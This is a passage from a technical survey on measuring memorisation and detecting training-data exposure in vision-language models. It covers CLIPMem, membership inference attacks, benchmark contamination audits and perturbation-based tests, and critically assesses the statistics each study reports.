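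Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, avoided training the second model by using a ready-made text model instead. It finds similar captions in a public set and predicts that the picture being tested contains the same objects as the pictures with those captions. This let them test released models, which generally memorised less than similar models trained on part of the data. The substitute is less reliable for single pictures. In a related test with image-only models, different reference methods agreed on only about 40% of pictures, so the verdict on one photograph could depend on the reference chosen.

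### Why wrong captions leave the strongest trace

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, object that the déjà vu test depends on accurate object-detection software and a suitable public collection. It also covers only objects, not how they are arranged. The table above supports the objection about the collection, since changing it raised the gap by half or more. Jayaraman and colleagues had already argued that the software's labelling mistakes affect both models equally and so mostly cancel. The objection about arrangement still stands, and it is crucial for the Obama photograph, because the test might recover "shoe", "scale" and "mirror", but the joke depends on the shoe being on the scale.

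Wang and colleagues' own measure, CLIPMem, compares pictures and captions directly. For a model $f$, they first compute how much better the picture $x$ and its caption $y$ match each other than they match unrelated material:

$$A(f) = \text{sim}(x, y) - \operatorname*{mean}_{t}\,\text{sim}(x, t) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i}\,\text{sim}(i, y)$$

Here $\text{sim}$ is the cosine similarity of the vectors that $f$ produces, $t$ runs over unrelated captions and $i$ over unrelated pictures. CLIPMem is then the difference between the model trained on the pair and the reference model $g$:

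$$\text{CLIPMem}(x,y) = A(f) - A(g)$$

The researchers rescale the results so that 0 means no memorisation and 1 is the maximum.

Both models were trained on about 70,000 captioned photographs from the COCO collection, with 5,000 candidates that only the first model received. One experiment shuffled the captions of 500 candidates, so that each picture had another picture's caption. These pairs scored 0.586 on average, compared with 0.440 for candidates with correct captions.

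This follows from subtracting the reference model's score. If a photograph of a fire hydrant has the caption "a fire hydrant", the reference model will match the two without having trained on them, so $A(g)$ is high and the difference is small. If the caption is "two men playing tennis", a model can't match the pair from general knowledge and has to memorise it. Among COCO's own captions, one of the ten highest scores went to "I am unable to see an image above", which someone evidently wrote when the picture failed to load.

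The same reasoning applies to text. In the study with 400 models, the most memorised texts were unusual, such as tables and passages in capitals or mixed languages. This is another reason to look for details that the pixels don't support, such as the date of the Obama photograph.

Wang and colleagues also conclude that CLIP's text encoder memorises more than its image encoder. This matters because most vision-language models keep only the image encoder, so anything stored in the text encoder would be lost. But the evidence is thin. With a measure for single encoders, they report 0.209 for the text encoder and 0.168 for the image encoder, but in a later comparison they give 0.209 for the image encoder as well. Varying the captions did not clearly help more than varying the pictures either:

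| Training material for each COCO photograph | CLIPMem | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| One picture, one caption | 0.438 | 63.1% |
| Five generated pictures, one caption | 0.424 | 64.6% |
| One picture, five captions | 0.423 | 64.9% |
| Five generated pictures, five captions | 0.417 | 64.8% |

Using five captions instead of one slightly reduced the average memorisation score without reducing accuracy. It made little difference to the ten most memorised pairs, which averaged 0.792 with one caption and 0.790 with five.

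One result seems to contradict the idea that single exposures leave little trace. In a run with about 7 million pairs from the photo site Flickr, each used only once, the average score was 0.425, almost as high as the 0.438 after 100 passes over COCO. These averages are hard to compare because the rescaling divides each score by the range of scores in that experiment, so a run with weak memorisation throughout could still get a high average. The same problem affects the comparison between a larger model (0.457) and a smaller one (0.438), although one would expect the larger model to score higher. Some captions in the Flickr run may also have accompanied many pictures, such as "Day Four set here. Entire Japan collection here.", which was among the most memorised.

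### Training answers that came back without the evidence

CLIP matches pictures with text but doesn't write text itself. For models that do, the clearest evidence comes from Pinto, Rauschmayr and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting Training Data from Document-Based VQA Models*. They trained models to answer questions about scanned documents, then covered the answer on each page with a white box and asked the training question again. If a page shows a travel destination only once and the box hides it, a model that still names it has either guessed or remembered it.

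To distinguish memorised answers from guesses, the researchers trained a reference model of the same design without the test pages. They checked about 5,400 questions by hand and kept 4,654, discarding those where the answer was still visible or easy to infer. An answer counted as memorised if only the model trained on the page could give it.

Donut, a small model built for documents, gave 63 memorised answers, or 1.4% of the 4,654. Some were names or serial numbers that occurred only once in a training set of about 40,000 questions. As the researchers shrank the training pages, the number rose to 109, 168 and finally 756, or 16%. At low resolution the model can't read the answer from the page, so it can reduce its training error only by storing the answer. The same could happen with captions. If a training copy of the Obama photograph is so small that the toe disappears, a model can learn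 to mention the toe only by memorising the text.

In a two-model comparison, luck can look like memorisation, so Pinto and colleagues checked their results with the more compute-intensive method. They trained models on 50 random splits of the data, with each page in 25 of them. For most of the answers they had classed as memorised, almost all the models that gave the answer had been trained on the page.

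The memories depended on the wording of the question more than on the exact image:

- **Slightly altered pages.** When the researchers rotated, shifted or brightened the page, more answers came back than when they reworded the question.
- **No text on the page.** Donut's 63 memorised answers fell to 26 when they erased all the text and left the layout.
- **The right question with another document.** Donut gave four answers, and another model, Pix2Struct, gave 21.
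- **The right document with another question.** No model gave a memorised answer.

A stored caption might likewise come out when someone asks for a caption and stay hidden when they ask why the men are laughing.

The largest model in the study, PaLI-3, had 5 billion parameters and had already trained on pictures and text from the web. At high resolution, its reference model also produced most of the hidden answers that PaLI-3 did, often because they were general knowledge, such as the meaning of an acronym. PaLI-3 was also the best at reading documents, which fits the idea that models memorise less when they can read more.

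To reduce memorisation, the researchers added copies of the training pages with the answers covered and trained the models to reply that the answer was not present. This cut the number of memorised answers to two for Donut and zero for the other models, and improved the models' scores on new documents.

### Memories that cross between text and pictures

A model may have trained on Karpathy's list without the photograph. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model shown a picture can recall something it learned only from text. They invented 100 people, generated portraits and written descriptions of them, and trained Gemma 3 to name each person from either the portraits or the descriptions.

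Models trained only on descriptions could name people from portraits, but less often than from new descriptions. Transfer from portraits to descriptions was better. Larger models were more accurate with both, but switching between the two reduced their accuracy about as much as it did for smaller models. Gemma's training repeated these 100 people up to 100 times, so the experiment shows that such recall is possible, but not that it is common for something that appeared only once in web training data.

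A model can also store a picture without being able to describe it accurately. In *Modal Aphasia* (2025), Aerni, Swanson and colleagues asked ChatGPT-5 to draw and, separately, describe nine famous film posters from memory. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on a checklist, and the descriptions failed 45%. One description put a wand in Harry Potter's hand where the poster shows a sword. A poor description from memory is therefore weak evidence that a picture was absent from training.

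### How often models recite web captions

Few researchers have measured how often current vision-language models recite the caption that came with a web picture when shown that picture. In 2024, Bordes and colleagues said that how to expose this kind of memory in models like LLaVA was an open question, and in late 2025 Aerni and colleagues still found little work on memorisation across text and pictures. Pinto and colleagues reported rates of 1.4% to 16%, but they studied small models soon after training on one narrow task, so those rates can't be used as estimates for web captions.

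A test for remembered captions would also need a baseline, because models can produce short texts word for word by chance. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) gave the beginnings of Wikipedia passages to OLMo 2, a language model with public training data. It produced the next ten tokens correctly for 7.5% of the passages in its training data and about 1.8% of comparable passages that were not, so roughly a quarter of the apparent memories could be lucky predictions.

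The captions in the LLaVA example are about as short as these continuations, and the picture makes their words even easier to predict, so an exact match with "a man standing on a scale" would be very weak evidence of memorisation. A fair test would compare old captions with captions from the same source that appeared after the model's training ended. For the Obama photograph, these could be captions of newer White House photographs. If a model got the date, the place and the trip director's full name right for the old photograph, but never got such details right for the new ones, its success would probably not be due to chance.

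## Testing for training exposure when the data are closed

If a model's training data are closed and nobody can retrain it, an investigator can still look for traces of the Obama photograph in the model's behaviour. Membership inference means judging from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. Researchers call the methods attacks because someone could also use them to find out, for example, whether a medical model was trained on a particular patient's scans. Several attacks looked successful in 2024 and 2025, but most of those that researchers have since retested more fairly did little better than chance.

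### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A membership test gives each picture a score and flags the picture as "seen" in training if the score passes a threshold. To measure the test's errors, researchers need some pictures that the model trained on and some that it didn't. The detection rate is the share of seen pictures that the test flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of unseen pictures that it flags. A looser threshold raises both rates.

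The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarises all possible thresholds in one number. It is the chance that a random seen picture scores higher than a random unseen one, counting ties as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{seen}} > s_{\text{unseen}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_{\text{seen}} = s_{\text{unseen}})$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Below 0.5, the unseen pictures tend to score higher.

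Anyone accusing a developer of training on a picture needs a test with few false alarms, so papers often also report the detection rate at a false-positive rate of 5%. A test can have a high AUROC and, at that rate, still miss most of the pictures the model was trained on.

The attacks differ in what they measure and therefore in the access they need:

| What the attack measures | What the investigator needs |
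|---|---|
| Confidence in the caption's words | The caption and the model's word probabilities |
| How concentrated the word probabilities are | The picture and the full probabilities |
| How much blurring the picture changes its image vectors | The picture and the model's internal vectors |
| How much blurring the picture changes its description | The picture and the model's answers |
| How much a higher temperature pulls answers away from the training text | Pictures with their questions and training answers, and control of the temperature |
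| How similar repeated descriptions are | The pictures and the model's answers |

The most direct signal is the probability the model assigns to the caption's words. One test, Min-K%, averages the log-probabilities of only the least probable words, because a model trained on a caption should assign even its unusual words higher probabilities than it otherwise would. In the Obama caption, "Nicholson" might be such a word. But if the developer rewrote the caption before training, the test is being run on the wrong text.

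### Three ways to look for a trace

Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, built an early attack that needs no caption. The model first describes the picture. Software then feeds the picture, the instruction and the description back into the model and reads the probabilities for the next token at each position. If the model has trained on the picture, it should be more confident, so the probabilities should be concentrated on fewer tokens. The attack measures this with the Rényi entropy:

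$$H_\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\log\sum_j p_j^{\alpha}$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\alpha$ controls how much the less probable tokens count. With $\alpha = 0.5$, probabilities of 98%, 1% and 1% give an entropy of 0.35, while 50%, 30% and 20% give 1.06. The final score is the average entropy over the positions where it is highest, and a low score suggests that the picture was in the model's training data.

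The researchers tested the attack on 300 seen photographs from COCO, whose images came from Flickr, and 300 unseen ones uploaded to Flickr in 2024. With the best settings, the AUROC was 0.743 for LLaVA 1.5 and 0.795 for MiniGPT-4, another open model. These figures somewhat overstate how well the attack would work in practice, because the best settings differed between models and an investigator with a single photograph would not know which to use. The researchers also reported 0.815 for GPT-4, but nobody outside OpenAI can check which pictures GPT-4 trained on.

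Hu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, studied instruction-tuning data. They split LLaVA's examples at random, trained the model on one part and held out the rest, then compared the model's answers with the original ones. The AUROC for single examples was only 0.567, so they combined evidence across sets of examples.

Averaging helps because random differences between examples cancel while a small, consistent difference remains. If the scores are independent and follow normal distributions with equal spread, the AUROC for sets of $n$ examples is

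$$\text{AUROC}_n = \Phi\big(\sqrt{n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC}_1)\big)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A single-example AUROC of 0.567 becomes about 0.78 for 20 examples and 0.95 for 100. A photographer could therefore test a whole portfolio with some hope of success, even if the same attack says almost nothing about one photograph.

Hu and colleagues designed four versions of their attack for investigators with different resources:

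- **A substitute model.** The investigator trains a similar model on similar data and learns how its answers differ between seen and unseen sets. With LLaVA, this was right more than 80% of the time for sets of only five examples.
- **A reference set.** The investigator compares the suspected set with examples that the model can't have seen, such as newer ones.
- **Two temperatures.** If the model has trained on an answer, the words of that answer should lead by a wide margin at a low temperature, and raising the temperature should remove more of that lead. On reasoning questions, the AUROC was 0.79 for sets of 20 and 0.94 for sets of 100. On detailed descriptions it was only 0.64 and 0.83, probably because a model can describe a picture in much the same way whether or not it has seen it.
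- **Pictures only.** The model describes each picture ten times, and the attack treats similar descriptions as a sign of training.

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Image Corruption-Inspired Membership Inference Attacks against Large Vision-Language Models*, expected that damaging a picture would change a model's output less if the model had seen the picture in training. They blurred each picture slightly and compared the image vectors before and after. On the Flickr test, this method had an AUROC of 0.881 for LLaVA 1.5, but at a 5% false-positive rate it detected only a third of the seen pictures. To test without access to the vectors, they blurred the pictures more heavily and compared the model's descriptions of the original and blurred versions. The AUROC fell to 0.652 and the detection rate to 13.7%.

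One of Wu and colleagues' own checks casts doubt on the better result. When they used only the CLIP image encoder inside LLaVA, the AUROC was 0.885. LLaVA's developers had left that encoder unchanged during training, so the signal can't have come from LLaVA's training. Wu and colleagues suggest that the photographs were in CLIP's training data, but blurring may also simply affect the two groups of photographs differently. The attack failed when the unseen pictures came from the image generator DALL-E, because blurring affected many generated pictures less than it affected real ones. The score evidently depends on the kind of picture as well as on any memory of it.

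### When the pictures give the answer away

COCO's photographs date from before 2014, while the unseen photographs in the Flickr test date from 2024 or later. An attack could therefore do well by telling old photographs from new ones.

Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) checked this in *OpenLVLM-MIA* without using the audited model. They ran the pictures through DINOv2, an unrelated image encoder, and trained a simple classifier to separate seen pictures from unseen ones. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.949 and detected 81% of the seen pictures at a 5% false-positive rate. None of the attacks in the Flickr test described above did as well.

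In *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) got an even higher AUROC, 0.991, with a small classifier trained on 300 of the pictures. A list of the objects in each photograph was enough to reach 0.82, because the older set had more wildlife, such as giraffes, and the newer one more man-made things, such as ships. On the test with DALL-E pictures, ten numbers describing fine texture gave 0.996. According to *FiMMIA* (2025), classifiers that use only the data beat the best attacks on most tests of this kind that combine text with other media.

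A classifier's success doesn't prove that the attacks used the same cues. To test whether they did, Zhu and colleagues took two groups of pictures from different sources. The models had trained on both groups, so there was no difference in exposure to detect, yet the Rényi attack separated them with an AUROC of up to 0.909.

Miyamoto and colleagues then built a fairer test. They trained a LLaVA-style model entirely on public data, so they knew which pictures it had used at each stage of training. For each of three stages, they chose 1,000 seen pictures and 1,000 unseen ones of a similar kind and date. They ran ten variants of attacks that use word probabilities, including the Rényi attack and Min-K%.

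| Training stage | AUROC without the model | AUROC of the attacks | Best detection rate at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | 0.554 | 0.450–0.526 | 7.8% |
| Connecting network | 0.583 | 0.407–0.513 | 7.5% |
| Instruction tuning | 0.515 | 0.484–0.527 | 6.8% |

A test that flagged pictures at random would detect 5%. With 1,000 pictures in each group, the sampling error on an AUROC near 0.5 is about 0.013. The highest of the 108 results, 0.527, is two sampling errors above chance, but with that many results, one this high is no evidence of a working attack.

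The lowest value, 0.407, is too far below 0.5 to be chance. It comes from the stage where the classifier that did not use the model did best, so it probably reflects a difference between the picture sources that the matching, though good, did not remove.

The researchers also relied on file hashes to check that the unseen pictures were not in the training data, but hashes miss altered copies. If some of these pictures were in the data as altered copies, the attacks may work slightly better than they appear to.

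Zhu and colleagues' results make it unlikely that such flaws explain the failure. They tested four families of open models on COCO's own split between training and test pictures, where a classifier that ignored the models scored 0.49. No attack reached 0.60, and comparing repeated descriptions scored only between 0.505 and 0.533 for three of the models. So if a model describes the Obama photograph nearly the same way ten times, that is almost no evidence that it trained on the photograph. Even classifiers with access to the models' internal vectors mostly stayed below 0.65.

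These comparisons don't cover every attack. Neither team tested the blurring method on matched pictures. In *DistractMIA*, Tang, Zhu and Yang (2026) propose a newer attack for models that return only text. It adds distracting content to a picture and measures whether repeated answers stay stable or mention the addition. For any new attack, it makes sense to check first how well a classifier can separate the test pictures without using the model.

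Zhu and colleagues name three situations in which membership inference is more practical: when the developer has made several passes over a small dataset, when the investigator has the text that accompanied the picture in training, and when the investigator can test a whole set of pictures. For the Obama photograph, the most promising option is to test the caption, provided that the developer kept its wording and the service reveals word probabilities.

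Newer White House photographs are a risky baseline for all these scores because the cameras, rooms and people have changed. They are a better baseline for exact dates and full names, since a change of camera doesn't help a model guess a date.

### What a positive result is worth

The meaning of a positive result depends on how likely exposure was beforehand. Suppose that 10% of the pictures an investigator tests were in the training data, and that the test detects 60% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. Among 1,000 pictures, 100 were in the data and the test flags 60 of them. It also flags 90 of the other 900. Only 60 of the 150 flagged pictures were in the training data, so a positive result means a 40% chance of exposure. In general,

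$$P(\text{seen} \mid \text{flagged}) = \frac{p\,d}{p\,d + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the prior probability, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false-positive rate. The table compares this hypothetical test with the best detection rate from Miyamoto and colleagues' matched pictures, 7.8% at a 5% false-positive rate.

| Probability before the test | Hypothetical test: flagged | Hypothetical test: not flagged | Best matched result: flagged | Best matched result: not flagged |
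|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40% | 5% | 15% | 10% |
| 50% | 86% | 31% | 61% | 49% |
| 90% | 98% | 80% | 93% | 90% |

The Obama photograph has been on the web for years, so the starting probability that a model trained on a large part of the web has seen it may well be near 90%. The attacks that Miyamoto and colleagues tested would then barely change that probability in either direction. Even after a negative result from the hypothetical test, the chance of exposure would still be 80%.

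These calculations also assume that the investigator knows the false-positive rate. A rate measured on photographs from 2024 may be badly wrong for a photograph from 2010. Repeating the same attack on the same picture doesn't solve this, because whatever made the picture look familiar the first time will usually do so again.

### An audit of medical benchmarks

*Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* shows how easily a detector can produce a convincing false alarm. Xu, Wu and Ryu used four detectors to audit four open models on SLAKE, PathVQA and VQA-RAD, three public sets of questions about medical images. They then checked each detector.

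| What the detector looked for | First result | After checking |
|---|---|---|
| SLAKE pictures with a very close match among 1.85 million figures from medical papers | 19.8% of pictures with one encoder, 4.2% with another | The matches showed different patients, with one possible exception |
| Scores that depend on a test's published order | 2 of 12 combinations of model and test | One also appeared in a model with no known medical training |
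| Answers that one model finds much easier than the others do | About 24% of SLAKE questions, for two of the models | About 20% for the model with no known medical training |
| Questions that are unusually easy for two models at once | The same 25 SLAKE questions topped both models' lists | The same 25 topped its list too |

The two encoders flagged 20 different pictures between them. The researchers looked at each match and found similar sources rather than copies, with the same kind of scan from the same angle but different anatomy, markings or dates. The models also did not consistently give higher probabilities to the right answers for flagged pictures.

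The last two detectors failed when the researchers added BLIP-2, an older general-purpose model with no documented training on these medical questions. Both detectors rely on Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% that adjusts for how spread out the probabilities are. The third subtracts the median score of the other models, which works only if all the models' scores behave in the same way. Suppose that model $m$'s score on question $i$, without any memorisation, is

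$$s_{i,m} = g_m e_i + b_m$$

where $e_i$ is how easy the question is, $g_m$ how strongly the model's score responds to easiness and $b_m$ a constant. The difference from the median is then roughly $(g_m - \tilde g)\,e_i + (b_m - \tilde b)$, where $\tilde g$ and $\tilde b$ are the typical values for the other models. If $g_m$ is larger than $\tilde g$, every very easy question looks memorised.

Two of the four models, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3, scored low on SLAKE throughout. This pulled the median down and made the other two seem to have memorised many questions, mostly ones with short, predictable answers such as "yes" and "no". The same 25 questions ranked highest for both of those models and for BLIP-2, which suggests that the questions were just easy for models of this kind. Before the BLIP-2 result, the two models' agreement had looked like a sign of shared training data, since chance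 would produce an overlap of less than one question.

The order-based test starts from a different idea. The order of the questions in a published test is usually arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file should have no preference for it. A model that trained on the file might find the questions more probable in their published order than in a shuffled one. With 10,000 shuffles, the p-value is

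$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{shuffles that score at least as high as the published order}\}}{10{,}001}$$

LLaVA-OneVision had a p-value of 0.002 on PathVQA, but BLIP-2 had a similar one, 0.0016, so the researchers attributed the result to the way the file groups its questions. On SLAKE, Qwen2.5-VL had a p-value of 0.0005, while the general-purpose models BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP had 0.31 and 0.97. The Qwen result is still significant after correction for running 27 such tests, with a p-value of about 0.014. The researchers call it the strongest candidate for memorisation among the three benchmarks.

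That result is weaker than it sounds. The researchers explain that new shuffles need only the saved scores for single questions, without running the model again. Those scores can show that the model does better in some parts of the file than in others, but not that it remembers which question comes next. If SLAKE groups similar questions together, a model that is good at one kind could produce the same pattern without having seen the file. Two models didn't show the pattern, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, especially since InstructBLIP also lacked the PathVQA pattern that BLIP-2 showed.

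On a public copy of a fourth collection, OmniMedVQA, all five models tested showed an order effect, but BLIP-2 did not. The same reservation applies, though exposure is quite plausible here because the copy contains only training material. The order-based test needs a file with many examples, so it doesn't work on a single photograph.

### Naming a film from one frame

A more specific test asks the model for something that the picture doesn't show. *DIS-CO* (Duarte, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gave models frames from 100 films and asked for the titles. Each film supplied 100 frames with important characters and 40 "neutral" ones, such as landscapes, objects or minor characters. The method needs only the model's text answers, and a free answer is much harder to guess than a choice from a list.

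The researchers used several controls:

- **New films.** Films released in 2024 or later came out after the models' training data ended, so they show how often a model can guess a title.
- **Written descriptions.** The models also had to name each film from a detailed description of the frame. The stricter version of the test ignores any frame whose description was enough.
- **Neutral frames.** These make it harder to recognise a film from a famous character.
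- **Human viewers.** Ten people tried to identify 200 of the pictures, including some from films they had not seen.

The table shows how often GPT-4o named the right film from neutral frames.

| What GPT-4o received | Older films | New films |
|---|---|---|
| Description only | 12.8% | 0.1% |
| Frame | 33.8% | 0.2% |
| Frame, ignoring those with a sufficient description | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Frame and four titles to choose from | 72.1% | 41.0% |

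People named 19.0% of neutral frames from films they had seen and 2.3% from films they hadn't. Duarte and colleagues conclude that the models had probably trained on some of the copyrighted material.

The results are good evidence that GPT-4o had learned something about how these films look, but weaker evidence that it had trained on the films themselves, because stills, trailers and illustrated reviews are common on the web. New films don't control for this, since a model can hardly name a film it has never heard of. The test separated old films from new ones with an average AUROC of 0.858 when the models saw only written descriptions of neutral frames, and 0.930 with the frames. The descriptions are a better control than new films, but a small model wrote them, and they may leave out a costume or a style of animation that identifies the film.

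A model's failure to name a film is weak evidence that it was not trained on that film. When the researchers trained a version of Qwen2-VL to answer "Copyrighted Content" for frames from *Moana*, about 500 frames were enough to stop it giving the title. It also began to give that answer for 62.5% of the neutral frames from *The Lion King*, a film that was not part of this training. A developer could use the same method to hide a model's knowledge without removing it.

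An investigator could crop the Obama photograph to a part of the locker room with no people in it, then ask the model when and where the picture was taken. The exact date would suggest that the model was trained on text about this photograph, provided that the file carried no date and the model could not search the web. The investigator should also test similar crops from unpublished photographs of locker rooms, in case the model gives that date for every locker room.

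## Rewording the caption and altering the picture

Membership scores are used to detect traces of training in a model's response to an unaltered picture. An investigator can also change the picture or its caption so that a memorised answer no longer fits. If a model has stored the caption of the Obama photograph word for word, it should be worse at filling in a missing word once the caption is reworded. If it has stored the story about the toe, it may repeat that story even after someone edits out the toe. A model that reads the picture should handle both changes.

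The change may also make the task harder for everyone. A reworded caption can be clumsy, and an edited photograph can have a smudge where the toe was, so a model that has never seen the photograph might do worse too. The investigator therefore needs a control and has to compare two changes in accuracy:

$$D = (A'_{\text{suspect}} - A_{\text{suspect}}) - (A'_{\text{control}} - A_{\text{control}})$$

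Here $A$ is the accuracy before the change and $A'$ is the accuracy after it. The control might be a model that wasn't trained on the material, or similar pictures that the model can't have seen. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% on the suspect pictures and from 80% to 65% on the controls, memory is needed to explain only five of the 20 points.

A test needs the unaltered picture as well. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) presents PriVE-Bench, a test that pairs original pictures with altered ones. The original shows whether the model can answer the question at all, and the alteration makes the visible answer differ from the usual one. Without the original, a wrong count on the altered picture might only mean that the model is bad at counting.

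### Filling in a missing word

In *Both Text and Images Leaked!* (2024), Song, Lai and colleagues present MM-Detect, a method that includes a test for remembered captions:

1. Google Translate turns the caption into Chinese and back into English, which usually changes the wording and keeps the meaning.
2. Software finds the nouns, adjectives and verbs in each version and hides one of them at random.
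3. The model gets the picture with the original caption, and separately with the reworded one, and has to supply the missing word.

A model can often read the missing word off the picture, so a right answer alone is no sign of memory. The test looks for models that do better with the original wording. For $n$ captions, let $N$ be the number of right answers with the original wording and $N'$ the number with the new wording. The correct rate before rewording, the correct rate after it and their difference are

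$$\text{CR} = \frac{N}{n}, \qquad \text{PCR} = \frac{N'}{n}, \qquad \Delta = \text{PCR} - \text{CR}$$

A clearly negative $\Delta$ suggests that the model has memorised some of the original captions. A second measure, $\Phi$, is the share of captions that the model got right before the rewording and wrong after it. Song and colleagues use it to look for individual leaked captions that the overall difference might hide.

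To check the method, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 with and without 1,000 captioned pictures from NoCaps, a captioning test.

| Training data | Original captions | Reworded captions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without NoCaps | 33.0% | 32.1% | −0.9 |
| NoCaps early in training | 37.5% | 32.0% | −5.5 |
| NoCaps late in training | 38.7% | 32.6% | −6.1 |

Late exposure raised the score on the original captions by 5.7 points but the score on the reworded ones by only 0.5, so almost all of the gain depended on the original wording. With the clean version as the control, $D$ is −5.2 points. Placing the captions in the middle of training gave a smaller effect (−3.4 points), as did leaking only some of them.

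The check is convincing because the clean model shows what happens without exposure. Released models had no such control, so Song and colleagues set fixed cut-offs based on these experiments. A difference of −1.1 or lower counts as minor leakage, −2.4 or lower as partial and −5.0 or lower as severe. They applied the test to twelve models from 2023 and 2024, using 1,000 captions from each of three sets. COCO and NoCaps are established benchmarks, and Vintage is a newer set of captioned artworks included for contrast.

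| Model | COCO | NoCaps | Vintage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −0.6 | −2.4 | −0.7 |
| VILA1.5-3B | +1.4 | +1.4 | +0.7 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | −1.9 | −1.4 | +0.3 |
| Fuyu-8B | +1.0 | −0.2 | +0.9 |
| Idefics2-8B | −1.2 | −5.1 | −1.5 |
| Phi-3-Vision | +0.5 | −3.6 | −5.7 |
| Yi-VL-6B | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.9 |
| InternVL2-8B | −1.4 | −1.8 | +0.7 |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Tiny | −2.4 | −1.2 | −0.6 |
| GPT-4o | −3.7 | +0.9 | +2.1 |
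| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −2.2 | +0.8 | −5.3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −2.7 | +0.7 | −2.2 |

Song and colleagues conclude that contamination is widespread. The numbers support much less than that, because most of the differences are within sampling error. The error depends on how many answers changed in either direction. The share that went from wrong to right is $\Phi + \Delta$, so the standard error is about

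$$\sqrt{\frac{2\Phi + \Delta - \Delta^2}{n}}$$

with $\Phi$ and $\Delta$ as fractions. For LLaVA on NoCaps, $\Phi$ is 17.9% and the standard error is 1.8 points. Of the 36 differences in the table, only three are more than two standard errors below zero: Idefics2 on NoCaps, and Phi-3-Vision and Gemini on Vintage. Chance alone would produce about one. Phi-3-Vision's result on Vintage is too large for chance, but it comes from the set that was supposed to have little leakage. Either the model had trained on those captions, or back-translation makes them harder.

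The cut-offs are also too fine for the precision of the measurement. The version of LLaVA that Song and colleagues retrained without NoCaps had a difference of −0.9 on NoCaps, which counts as no leakage. The released LLaVA had −2.4, which counts as partial leakage, but chance could easily explain the 1.5-point gap between the two. VILA's published results for COCO and NoCaps are identical in every column, which looks like a copying mistake.

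$\Phi$ is even harder to interpret. When the wording changed, GPT-4o lost 19.4% of the NoCaps captions but gained 20.3%. Most of these changes have nothing to do with memory, so the 19.4% loss doesn't show that many captions leaked.

### Is the reworded caption equally hard?

The test depends on the reworded caption being as easy to complete as the original. Song and colleagues checked that back-translation keeps the meaning. The average similarity in meaning was between 0.89 and 0.91, on a scale where 1 is identical, while the overlap in wording was much lower. But captions with the same meaning can still differ in difficulty. "A man rides a bike through the woods" might come back as "A man is cycling in the forest". The software picks the hidden word separately for each version, so the model might have to guess "bike" in one and "forest" in the other. "Forest" is harder in one respect,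 because "woods" would fit the picture equally well but count as wrong.

The clean LLaVA's −0.9 is the best evidence that this does not matter much on average, at least for that model and those captions. A model better at predicting natural English might lose more when a caption becomes slightly unnatural, even if it has never seen the caption.

Three adjustments would make the test more reliable. The investigator could hide the same word in both versions. They could compare two rewordings, since the model has presumably seen neither, to measure how much scores vary with wording alone. They could also use the score change on captions newer than the model's training data as the control.

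For a single caption, the most important choice is which word to hide. Hiding "scale" in the caption of the Obama photograph tells us very little, because the scale is visible in the picture, so "Nicholson" and "Austin" are better choices. Back-translation should keep these names and change the words around them. If a model supplies "Austin" for the original wording but for none of ten rewordings, it has probably memorised the sentence. If it supplies "Austin" every time, it has learned the fact, but could have learned it from any page about the photograph.

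Song and colleagues run a similar test on multiple-choice questions by shuffling the options. A model that has memorised the published order should lose accuracy. The largest drop was 5.3 points, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on training questions from ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. With 2,000 questions, that is well beyond chance, but it could still have a cause other than memorisation. If the right answer is often first in the original order and a model tends to pick the first option, shuffling will lower its score whether or not it was trained on the questions.

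Song and colleagues also found signs that some leakage entered during text-only training. They tested six language models, which serve as the text half of the tested vision-language models, on picture-dependent questions without the pictures. Llama 2 was right 25.6% of the time and the other five between 3.4% and 13.2%, although all were instructed to decline questions they couldn't answer. Llama 2 declined only 238 of 1,000 questions, so many of its right answers may have been guesses. The paper adds that models with leakier language models had higher values of $\Phi$, but the correlation across the six is only about 0.4. Text-only leakage is plausible, but these results are weak evidence of how much occurred.

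### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Rewording can only expose memory of a text. Park, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, leave the question alone and change the picture, so that a different option becomes right. In one example, a road sign shows a speed limit of 35 in the original and 45 in the new version. Their procedure has four steps:

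1. Software picks one of the wrong options at random as the new right answer.
2. GPT-4o writes a detailed caption for a version of the picture in which that option is right. It gets the question, the old answer and the new one, so that it can work out what has to change.
3. An image generator called Flux draws the new picture from the caption. An add-on, ControlNet, makes it follow the outlines of the original.
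4. A person discards every new picture that doesn't have one clear answer.

If altering the picture changes the correct answer, a model that reads the picture should give the new answer, while one that has memorised the original question and answer should tend to give the old one.

The last step removes many questions, mostly because image generators handle text and complicated shapes poorly. It left 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, a test with everyday scenes, and about a third of the 1,500 in MMStar, a test whose makers filtered out questions that a model can answer without the picture. OpenAI's o3 model could do much of this sorting. It kept 294 of the RealWorldQA pictures, 253 of which people had also kept.

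Park and colleagues then contaminated two open models by training them on the test questions themselves. They measure exposure as the degree of contamination:

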